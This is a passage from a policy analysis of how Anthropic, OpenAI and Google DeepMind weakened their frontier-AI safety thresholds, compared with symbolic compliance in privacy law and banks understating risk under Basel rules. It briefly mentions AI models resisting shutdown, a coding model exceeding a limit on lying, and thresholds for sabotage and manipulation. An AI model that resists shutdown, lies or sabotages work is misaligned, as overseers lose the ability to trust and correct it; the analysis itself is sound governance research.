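Suppose Anthropic trains a highly capable model while one careful rival is three months behind and one careless rival is four months behind. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither promise applies. It could proceed, but it would have to explain in a public Risk Report whether the benefits justified the risks. If its argument for proceeding relied heavily on the risks other companies were already creating, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report.

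In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones.

The rewrite also removed the lower of version 2.2's two thresholds for automated AI research. That threshold covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and it required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A model that could replace every junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress would not reach the remaining threshold, though it might fall under a new one for sabotage.

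Anthropic gave up promises about future safeguards but did not lower the ones it already had. One of those promises was security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic wrote that this situation, which it expected to face later, "has not yet arisen".

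The thresholds also became weaker because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

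Anthropic also argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said such security would probably require help from national security agencies.

The burden of the next safeguards explains the change better than ambiguous tests do. Anthropic's tests were also ambiguous in May 2025, but it acted cautiously and activated stronger safeguards against biological misuse, although it could not show that its model needed them. It says it managed this alone and at reasonable cost. The next safeguards might have required it to stop work for years.

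In Anthropic's account, the law contributed to weaker thresholds mainly by requiring too little. The company had hoped that governments would help impose safeguards on everyone by the time models reached the higher thresholds. It now describes an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which it would have to adopt those safeguards alone.

### When the pressure for change began

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post that gives his own views, not Anthropic's. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began in early 2025, before the EU Code was final and before California enacted SB 53.

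Karnofsky also wrote that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood those thresholds to require security against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in that time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or putting so much into security that the effect would be similar. One would expect this timing if the approaching thresholds had made the promise hard to keep.

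A smaller change from 2025 also fits this explanation. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its next security standard had to stop, and it activated the standard that same month. Anthropic said the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk, because the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, since the requirement could have been unnecessary as well as too difficult to meet in time.

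### The dispute over version 3.0

Many critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them will make future cooperation harder, though he credits the company for admitting the change in advance. He quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy.

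Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the company's old policy was a commitment they could not back out of. But he called the policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people held the company accountable for having made the promise.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says the company could always revise the policy, and that a rigid commitment can force it to act in ways that are no longer good for safety. He also thinks the old policy distorted risk assessment. This could happen, Williams and Freund explain, because a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to a pause. Fear of legal liability could create a similar incentive, but here the incentive came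 from a voluntary promise.

Karnofsky's best example also supports his critics. He believes Anthropic's models became much harder to jailbreak than they would have been without something very like the old policy, because it made many departments work on the problem. That policy tied the safeguards to a threshold and treated them as a condition of release. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and will grade its own progress on them, but it calls them "not hard commitments".

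Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a drawback, because a pause would have been a credible warning that Anthropic considered its models dangerous, and they doubt that a Risk Report with the same conclusion would cause as much concern.

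They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises to pause. Six weeks later, Meta made its ban on developing Critical models conditional, though it may already have been drafting that change.

Honesty is a good reason to drop a promise, but the threshold still became less specific. An outsider could name a situation in which Anthropic had to stop training under version 2.2. To do the same for version 3.0, the outsider would also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how careful its rivals were.

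SB 53's ban on misleading statements might have added some pressure to drop a promise that managers no longer intended to keep. Anthropic has not given this as a reason, though, and Karnofsky began arguing for the change before the law existed.

### A possible link to the law

Legal drafting may explain some smaller losses in the same rewrite. Version 3.0 leaves legal duties that "exceed or differ from" the policy to separate documents, so that the policy can focus on the most severe risks. One of these losses is the security-audit plans, which now appear only in the compliance document, in looser form. Williams and Freund found that the policy also no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks and gave no explanation for the change. The compliance document does cover those risks.

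Overlap with legal documents may make it easier for a company to cut a commitment from a voluntary policy, but it cannot explain much of the overall weakening. Of the 230 weakened commitments that Zhu counted across the industry, only eight were in the category for commitments that had moved elsewhere, which also includes promises that companies turned into recommendations.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

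OpenAI's April 2025 revision added its exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that if a rival released a dangerous, poorly protected model, the risk to the world could rise so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less.

The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom", but it could still allow safeguards to decline in steps. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own standard to 61% if it judged that attackers would use the rival's model instead. If another company then released a model that stopped only 30%, OpenAI could drop to 31%. It would then be less protective than the first rival but would still meet the rule, because it would be more protective than the second.

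Under the policy, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including models that other companies have released, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence these decisions even if OpenAI never formally used the exception.

Competition is the obvious explanation for the exception, but OpenAI may also have added it then because its models were approaching the risk thresholds. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Its earlier models were too weak to need the safeguards, so an exception would have had little use.

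OpenAI published its 2025 Preparedness Framework before California enacted SB 53, and the framework's commitments were already loose. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell et al., 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on which actions the policy demands, encourages, allows or refuses. That conclusion is harsh, since the policy calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical threshold, but OpenAI's leaders do make the final decisions about safeguards.

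### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The same revision removed persuasion from OpenAI's list of tracked risks. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, which covers only very large disasters. It said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

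Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but does not think this excuses OpenAI. The old Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model could surely contribute to harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind. Persuasion is also missing from the five "Research Categories" that OpenAI created for risks that did not yet meet its criteria.

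A draft of the EU Code may have influenced OpenAI's decision to drop its persuasion threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the draft had changed testing for disinformation from a requirement to something companies could choose to consider. Someone writing OpenAI's policy from that draft would have had less reason to keep the threshold. But the final Code covers manipulation, and OpenAI still did not restore the threshold. OpenAI also did not mention the Code when it explained the decision, so the draft may have had no influence.

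### Google DeepMind's threshold for faster research

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy dropped "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zhu quotes the old and new wording, which show that the sentence lost two other things besides the number.

| Part of the threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The model "can" accelerate AI development, or already has | It already has |
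| Amount | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" | "substantially accelerating" |
| Comparison | The pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 | "historical rates" |

The change in the evidence required may matter most. Suppose tests show that a new model could triple the pace of AI research, but Google has not yet used it for that. The model would have crossed the old threshold, but it would cross the new one only after it had accelerated progress. An early-warning test might flag it sooner.

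Google DeepMind gave no specific reason for the revision. Its announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), presented the change as a refinement of how the company assesses risk, and Zhu notes that it described the thresholds as "sharpened".

Google may have removed the twofold figure from its threshold because it had lost confidence in that number, as there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI progress. Or it may have expected its models to reach a twofold increase soon. A lawyer might have preferred a threshold without a number because California was about to enact SB 53, but the EU Code, which Google had signed, gave the company a reason to keep the number.

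The influence of competition is clearer in other parts of version 3.0. For the first time, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added compared with competitors' models when making deployment decisions. The company also said that its security recommendations would work only if the whole industry adopted them, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

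The same revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, about two months after the Commission published the final EU Code. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described it as a new category for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. The timing and subject are consistent with a threshold written to satisfy the law, but Google DeepMind had also done its own research on manipulation.

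Google DeepMind (2026) later described a manipulation study that randomly divided people into three groups. One group used no AI, one used a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and one used a model without such instructions. Researchers measured people's attitudes before and after, and also recorded their behavior. The company still calls its threshold "exploratory". OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months, with much the same science available, so immature measurement alone cannot explain OpenAI's decision.

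### Which explanation fits which change

| Change | Company's stated reason | Best fit | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from its security standard | They add little to the relevant risks | Models nearing thresholds | Whether this was a correction |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Rivals, ambiguous tests and safeguards beyond one company | Competition and models nearing thresholds | How much each contributed |
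| Anthropic removes its audit plans | None | Legal drafting | Whether it would have cut them anyway |
| OpenAI adds an exception for rivals | A rival's release could raise the overall risk | Competition | Whether approaching thresholds decided the timing |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | It does not meet the criteria | No clear fit | Whether the draft EU Code had any influence |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" | None | No clear fit | Whether measurement, approaching thresholds or lawyers caused it |
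| Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold | Expanding the risks it covers | Legal drafting | Whether its own research would have led to the same result |

The effects of competition and of models nearing a threshold are hard to separate because each increases the effect of the other. Suppose a company promises to pause for six months if a model crosses a threshold, and the pause would cost $2 billion because customers would move to rivals. If the company sees a 1% chance of having to pause next year, the promise has an expected cost of $20 million. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is $1 billion. Without close rivals, the pause might cost $200 million, so the expected cost would be $100 million even at a 50% chance. The promise becomes very expensive only when both pressures are strong, as they were at Anthropic by early 2026.

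Companies can remove numbers because of measurement problems, even without either pressure. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold, explaining that the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often. These reasons fit those changes, but they would not justify dropping a requirement to pause once the company had established that a model was dangerous.

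Naver, a South Korean company, had aimed to test its AI systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Zhu records that in July 2026 the company replaced that rule with separate criteria for context, use and impact. Naver's models are well behind the most advanced ones, so it is unlikely to have made the change because they were approaching a catastrophic threshold. Its own explanation is consistent with doubts about relying on a single measure of performance. But South Korea's AI law had taken effect that January, so this case is not evidence of what happens without legal pressure.

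Dated internal drafts with comments from researchers, executives and lawyers could show why thresholds were weakened in several of these cases. Anthropic's marked-up versions are the most detailed public record of any company's edits, but even they do not identify who asked for a change.

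## Evidence from privacy regulation

AI companies have not published the internal drafts that would show why their thresholds changed. In privacy law, researchers have interviewed the lawyers, engineers and compliance staff who turn legal duties into company practice, and have measured some of the results. They found many documents and procedures that satisfied a rule on paper but protected people poorly. They have much less evidence that companies gave up stricter rules they already had.

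### How companies reshape a vague law

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures improve the work. If a structure interferes with the work, the organisation can keep it for show and carry on as before. For example, a hospital might set up a quality committee to satisfy its accreditors while its doctors treat patients as they used to.

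Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied a similar idea to American employment law. She wanted to know why so much inequality by race and sex remained in workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later extended her theory to privacy. Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, describes her account in six stages, which run roughly as follows:

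1. A legislature passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work but does not define it.
2. Lawyers and personnel staff decide what the law means for their company, and treat it mainly as a risk of lawsuits.
3. They build visible structures, such as an anti-discrimination policy, a diversity office and a complaints procedure.
4. Disputes go to these structures first, so company employees interpret the law from day to day.
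5. The company uses the structures to defend itself when someone complains, and people start to see them as a sign of fairness.
6. Courts accept the structures as evidence that the company obeyed the law.

In the last stage, judges gradually move from mentioning that a company has a complaints procedure, to treating the procedure as relevant to whether discrimination occurred, to accepting its existence as sufficient proof that none did. The US Supreme Court contributed to this shift. In 1986 it suggested that a better complaints procedure could have strengthened an employer's defence against a sexual harassment claim, and in 1998 it created a formal defence along those lines. The employer still has to show that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedure.

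Symbolic compliance means adopting such structures while changing little of the conduct the law targets. A complaints procedure can help victims if the company takes it seriously, but another company could set up a review board that rejects every complaint. A judge who checked only whether a procedure existed would see little difference between the two.

Edelman's earlier *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* analysed when 52 organisations changed their personnel practices. She found that the civil rights laws of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and formal protections for employees spread. This is good evidence that a law can produce new structures that it does not specify, but it does not by itself show whether employers treated people more fairly.

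Edelman wrote about vague laws again in a 1992 article. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, she argued that the Civil Rights Act left employers to work out what discrimination meant and to measure their own compliance. SB 53 gives AI developers similar freedom over their risk thresholds.

### What Waldman found inside privacy programmes

Waldman argues that privacy law is going through the same process. His main examples are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and companies' settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which also enforces privacy rules. He interviewed privacy officers, lawyers, engineers and software vendors, surveyed people in the industry, and watched product demonstrations. His later book, *Industry Unbound*, draws on nearly four years of fieldwork,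 during which he read internal procedures and observed how companies design products.

The people he interviewed often thought of compliance as protection for the company. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." A group of privacy lawyers and officers all understood that the GDPR concerns risks to the people whose data a company holds. But some said companies' risk programmes often shifted towards the company's own risks, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

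The clearest example is the privacy impact assessment, in which a company is supposed to work out how a product could harm its users before building it. In *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman told Solove about two companies in his fieldwork that had reduced the assessment to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. One company told its engineers to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who had written the chart said they needed to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

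A company like this can show a regulator an assessment for every product. If a product leaked users' locations to advertisers, the company would still have assessed it as posing no privacy risk.

Software vendors helped such methods spread. An industry directory listed 51 privacy vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later. In ProMarket's *When We Outsource Privacy Compliance We May Undermine Privacy Protection*, Waldman reports that almost 72% of vendors at some point marketed their products as achieving GDPR compliance in general, although most products covered no more than two or three of the law's many requirements. A customer who relied on the marketing would not know which requirements were missing.

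Waldman does not think most privacy staff are cynical. A former chief privacy officer described serving "two masters", the regulators and the boss, and told him that a chief executive could sideline an officer who went too far. Several officers said they would welcome more specific legal requirements, because they could then tell executives that the company had no choice. If AI safety staff are in the same position, a law that requires a measurable threshold would help them more than one that requires the company to describe its approach.

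This evidence shows how hollow compliance comes about better than it shows how common it is. Waldman found some interviewees through earlier ones, which tends to select people who know and agree with each other, though he also recruited at engineering conferences and through mailing lists to reduce the problem. Many interviewees spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. He also did not compare these companies with similar ones that had no privacy programmes and might have treated their users even worse.

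Others in the field are less pessimistic. A privacy lawyer quoted in Axios's *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) called it a "false conclusion" to say assessments weren't working. Daniel Solove, the law professor who interviewed Waldman, accepts much of the criticism but thinks many privacy laws and programmes are generally good. Waldman wrote in 2020 that many compliance structures restrain abusive uses of data and that compliance had not become entirely symbolic. He has since become more sceptical, and told Solove that he saw no way an internal privacy programme could provide real accountability.

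### Consent banners

Consent banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking, are easier to measure than internal programmes because anyone can look at them. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues searched the UK's 10,000 most popular websites in September 2019 for banners made by the five largest vendors. They found 680 and used a program to record each banner's text, its pre-ticked boxes, and the number of clicks needed to accept or refuse.

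Under European law, consent requires a clear positive action, so continuing to browse or leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count. Regulators had also said that refusing should be as easy as accepting. Only 11.8% of the 680 banners met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from these rules. Some of the guidance was recent, so a few sites may have been slow to adapt, but the GDPR itself had explicitly ruled out pre-ticked boxes.

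The researchers then tested whether a banner's design affected consent, using a browser extension to show eight kinds of banner to 40 people. Moving the refuse button from the first page to a second page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but an increase of that size is a reason a company might prefer a banner that only appears to comply with the law.

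Nouwens and colleagues also describe other studies with similar results. Matte, Bielova and Santos reviewed 560 sites and found at least one violation on 54% of them. About one in eight of the 1,426 sites they tested reported a visitor's consent to advertisers before the visitor had chosen anything. An older study measured compliance with the EU's previous cookie rules over four years and found no change in the share of sites breaking them.

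Cookie banners did improve later. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) tracked 11,364 websites and found that banners with a way to refuse cookies gradually replaced those with only an "accept" button. The largest changes came in 2022 and from early 2024, four to six years after the GDPR took effect. French regulators had fined Google and Facebook in January 2022 for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept, but the study attributes the changes to many factors, so enforcement alone doesn't explain them.

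A company can improve its cookie banner without collecting less data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reviews research showing that many sites install tracking cookies before asking for consent and continue to collect data after a visitor refuses. Visitors usually cannot see what a site does after they press a button on the banner.

There is also evidence that the GDPR changed what companies did, not just their paperwork. Sanchez-Rola and colleagues, whose work Nouwens and colleagues summarise, examined 2,000 popular websites and found that consent platforms had reduced tracking, although 90% of the sites still used cookies that could identify individuals. Sørensen and Sokol found that tracking by outside companies fell on private websites between February and September 2018, with the largest change in advertising, but changed little on public institutions' sites.

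### The assessments that Facebook passed

A settlement that became binding in 2012 required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years and report to the US Federal Trade Commission. The accounting firm PwC carried out the 2017 assessment and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to a redacted copy obtained by the research and advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018).

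By then, the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The dates overlap closely:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | Cambridge Analytica collects the data |
| February 2015 | PwC's assessment period begins |
| Late 2015 | Facebook learns about the problem |
| February 2017 | PwC's assessment period ends |
| 2017 | PwC finds the privacy controls effective |

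EPIC's *FOIA Cases* gives the dates of the data collection. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* reports that outsiders did not know whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Either Facebook had not, and the assessment failed because PwC depended on the company for information, or PwC knew about one of the largest privacy failures in the company's history and still found its controls effective.

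Waldman thinks the FTC's orders made this kind of failure likely. In a full audit, the auditor examines evidence and reaches an independent conclusion, but the orders required only an "assessment", which could rely on statements by the company's managers. He read a similar 2012 report on Google, in which the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. He saw only a redacted version, so the hidden parts may have contained more evidence.

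In its next report on Facebook, PwC would have reached the opposite conclusion, that the controls were not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not complete the report, which it was working on while the FTC investigated Facebook. The investigation may have made the assessors more careful or given them facts they had lacked before.

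Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle the FTC's claims. The new order also requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to personally certify the company's compliance every quarter. Waldman objected that assessors could still base their work on documents supplied by Facebook. But MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that an independent assessment after the settlement found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Outside assessment therefore need not be symbolic, even when the company controls much of the evidence.

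### When vague law went with deeper practice

For their 2015 book *Privacy on the Ground*, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain. They found that companies had the strongest privacy practices in the United States and Germany, where the law was relatively ambiguous. In France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, privacy officers concentrated more on completing the required procedures. These findings seem to contradict Edelman's theory, which suggests that vague laws are the easiest for companies to satisfy on paper without changing their practices.

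The American officers described the law as a minimum. Waldman notes that several called themselves "stewards" of customers' data and saw their main task as keeping customers' trust. The FTC helped produce this attitude because its power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices had no fixed limits.

Suppose one country requires a company to file a form describing each database, and another lets a regulator sue over any use of data that customers would find unfair. A privacy officer in the first country can stop after filing the forms. An officer in the second has to think about what customers expect, because no form would protect the company if a new product caused a scandal.

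The finding is limited because Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, and relied largely on what these officers said about their own companies. Waldman also interviewed engineers and found that some made privacy decisions case by case, paying more attention to speed and efficiency than to the officers' ideas about trust. An officer could therefore sincerely describe a strong programme that had little influence on the company's products.

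Even so, when a law is vague and its regulator is active, a company can't be sure what the regulator will demand and may do more than the minimum to be safe. But under SB 53 the company writes the rule itself, so a vague threshold makes things harder for the state instead.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack is closer to the FTC's approach because it relies on similarly broad laws. If the lawsuit succeeds, AI companies may have the same reason to do more than the minimum.

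### One privacy programme for several laws

The evidence here for the central claim about compliance crosswalks is thin and indirect. None of these researchers set out to test whether a privacy programme becomes weaker when a company uses it to satisfy several laws. Edelman studied employment law, and Waldman's examples of hollow compliance mostly involve one law or one settlement at a time.

Companies buy products that promise to cover many laws at once. One vendor in Waldman's study advertised a "unified approach" to the GDPR, American health privacy law and federal security rules. Another, with 13 employees and no lawyers, said its technology made it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation". These claims show demand for a single programme, but not whether customers dropped stricter practices after buying one.

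A shared programme is also easier when the laws are very similar. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman found that most of more than fifty proposed American privacy laws combined similar individual rights with internal compliance duties. A company could satisfy most of them with one set of documents, as it could with the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such similar laws would leave few conflicts for a crosswalk to resolve, so any weakness would come mainly from the text they share.

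Some websites avoid the problem by following different rules in different places. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) examined 139 sites that seem to have changed their banner for American visitors. Of these, 115 showed Americans no banner, including 64 that showed Europeans a fully compliant one. They followed the stricter rule only where they thought they had to, even though the GDPR applies to European websites wherever their visitors live.

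An AI company can write separate documents for different laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but it can't vary every practice by jurisdiction. A website can show a different banner in each country, whereas a company that halts the training of a dangerous model to satisfy one regulator halts it for everyone.

A better test would start with companies that had detailed privacy rules under one law and then came under a second. Researchers could list every company rule that went beyond both laws, then compare how many these companies kept with how many were kept by similar companies that had only one law to satisfy. If the first group lost more of these rules, that would be good evidence that the mapping itself did harm.

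### Which conditions apply to AI thresholds

The privacy record is most relevant where AI companies face similar rules and similar checks. The table compares the main conditions.

| Condition | Privacy | AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What the law leaves open | The meaning of terms such as privacy "by design" | The thresholds themselves in California; less under the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers |
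| Who interprets it | Privacy staff, lawyers and vendors | Legal and safety staff, in proportions that vary between companies |
| How many companies a regulator must watch | Very many | Few |
| What outsiders can inspect | Banners and some tracking, but few internal decisions | Published policies and reports, but few tests of unreleased models |
| Whether harm provides feedback | Often, through leaks and scandals | Rarely for catastrophes, sometimes through smaller incidents |
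| What companies had before the law | Often weak or general promises | Some specific promises stricter than the law |

The last row limits the comparison. The privacy research mostly studied companies that met a new duty by adopting measures with little substance, while the question about AI thresholds is whether companies remove ones they already had. The privacy evidence therefore helps to explain why xAI refers to "risk tiers" that it never defines, or why Microsoft lists manipulation without giving it a threshold. It is less useful for explaining why OpenAI left its promise to halt out of its compliance document.

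The order of events also differs from Edelman's account. Employers created their complaints procedures after the Civil Rights Act, and courts took decades to accept them. AI companies wrote their safety policies before SB 53, and the law was built around them from the beginning, so a company can comply with much of it by having the right kind of document.

Symbolic compliance should be easier to catch among AI developers because there are few of them. A privacy regulator could not read the internal records of every website with a cookie banner, but the AI Office has only a few companies to supervise, so even a small staff could ask each one for the test results behind every decision to release a model.

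On the other hand, Nouwens and colleagues could judge 680 consent banners without anyone's permission, whereas people outside an AI company usually can't test a model before its release. The public therefore depends on the company to publish its threshold and its result. The public relied on both when xAI's coding model exceeded the company's limit on lying.

Waldman would judge a privacy programme by its results, not by how many documents it produced. That is sensible when a regulator can examine what a product does with people's data. It works badly for catastrophic risk, because the most important result may happen only once. Judged by results, a company that released ten inadequately tested models without a disaster could look as safe as one that had tested all ten properly. Test records and definite thresholds are also procedures, but they are closer to a result than a note that a committee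 met.

Illinois's yearly audits could avoid the mistakes of the FTC's assessments where thresholds are numerical, since auditors can check those independently if they insist on seeing the original test logs. If a threshold depends on the company's judgment, the auditor may have little to examine except the company's own account, which is roughly what Google's assessors relied on in 2012.

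## Evidence from financial regulation

Bank regulators have long relied on banks to measure their own risks, much as AI developers test their own models. Some of the regulators' rules set numerical thresholds, and these show what can go wrong when a threshold is precise but the bank supplies the measurement.

### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses before depositors lose anything, and most of it comes from shareholders. The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, sets international standards that countries write into law. Under its first accord, in 1988, regulators sorted loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights. Its second accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year.

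> Required capital = amount of the loan × risk weight × 8%

The table applies this to €100 million in company loans. The last three weights come from the second accord's formula, with standard values for every input except the chance of default.

| Method | Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Not used | 100% | €8.0 million |
| Bank's estimate | 1% | 92% | €7.4 million |
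| Bank's estimate | 0.5% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| Bank's estimate | 0.1% | 30% | €2.4 million |

A bank that halves its estimate from 1% to 0.5% needs €1.8 million less capital for the same loans. It can use that money to support more lending or return it to shareholders.

A supervisor can compare a bank's estimate of default risk with the defaults that follow, but one year of results is weak evidence. If a bank has 200 borrowers whose true chance of default is 1% each, there is a 40% chance that no more than one will default that year. That result would seem to confirm an estimate of 0.5%.

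### What happened at German banks

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from Germany's central bank to test whether the new rules distorted these estimates. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 adopted their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates for some loans where they affected its capital and for others where they did not.

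The table compares the two groups of loans at those 45 banks between 2008 and 2012. The default rates are the lowest and highest yearly figures.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported lower risk on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, yet more of those borrowers defaulted. The banks also charged those borrowers more, which suggests that lending staff recognised the risk.

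The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default, and the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected capital.

Poor modelling does not explain the gap, because supervisors tended to approve the best models first, and those models were better at predicting which borrowers would default. The estimates were too low by the largest margin where the bank had the most to gain, such as when it was short of capital. The problem was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs. The gap lasted through the recovery and did not appear in the comparison loans, which suggests that it was not just the result of unexpected defaults during the financial crisis.

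Behn and colleagues calculate that if the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They think the banks used the discretion the rules gave them, but they accept that other explanations are possible and do not accuse the banks of fraud.

When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks' default estimates for existing borrowers stayed about the same. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

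The same thing could happen to an AI threshold without any change to the published policy. A company could keep a threshold of 50% on a set of hacking challenges while its testers spent less time looking for the prompts that bring out a model's full ability. Zhu's comparison of policy versions would record that commitment as unchanged.

The European Central Bank found a similar problem across the euro area. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that the ECB's 2016–2021 review of banks' internal models produced more than 5,000 findings. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, weighted by risk) by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models reviewed. At a capital requirement of 8%, that is €22 billion in additional capital. Some of the increase may reflect stricter standards rather than biased estimates, but unbiased models would not have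 needed such a large correction in one direction.

Banks' estimates can also differ without any bias. In a Basel Committee exercise that Arnal and Lannoo describe, 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough that a bank with a true capital ratio of 10% could report anything from 8% to 12%. A reader might think a bank reporting 12% was much safer than one reporting 8%, even if the two held identical loans.

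### A floor under the banks' estimates

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how much a bank could gain from its own models. Under this output floor, a bank must use whichever of these two figures is higher:

- its risk-weighted assets according to its approved models
- 72.5% of what they would be under the regulator's standard weights.

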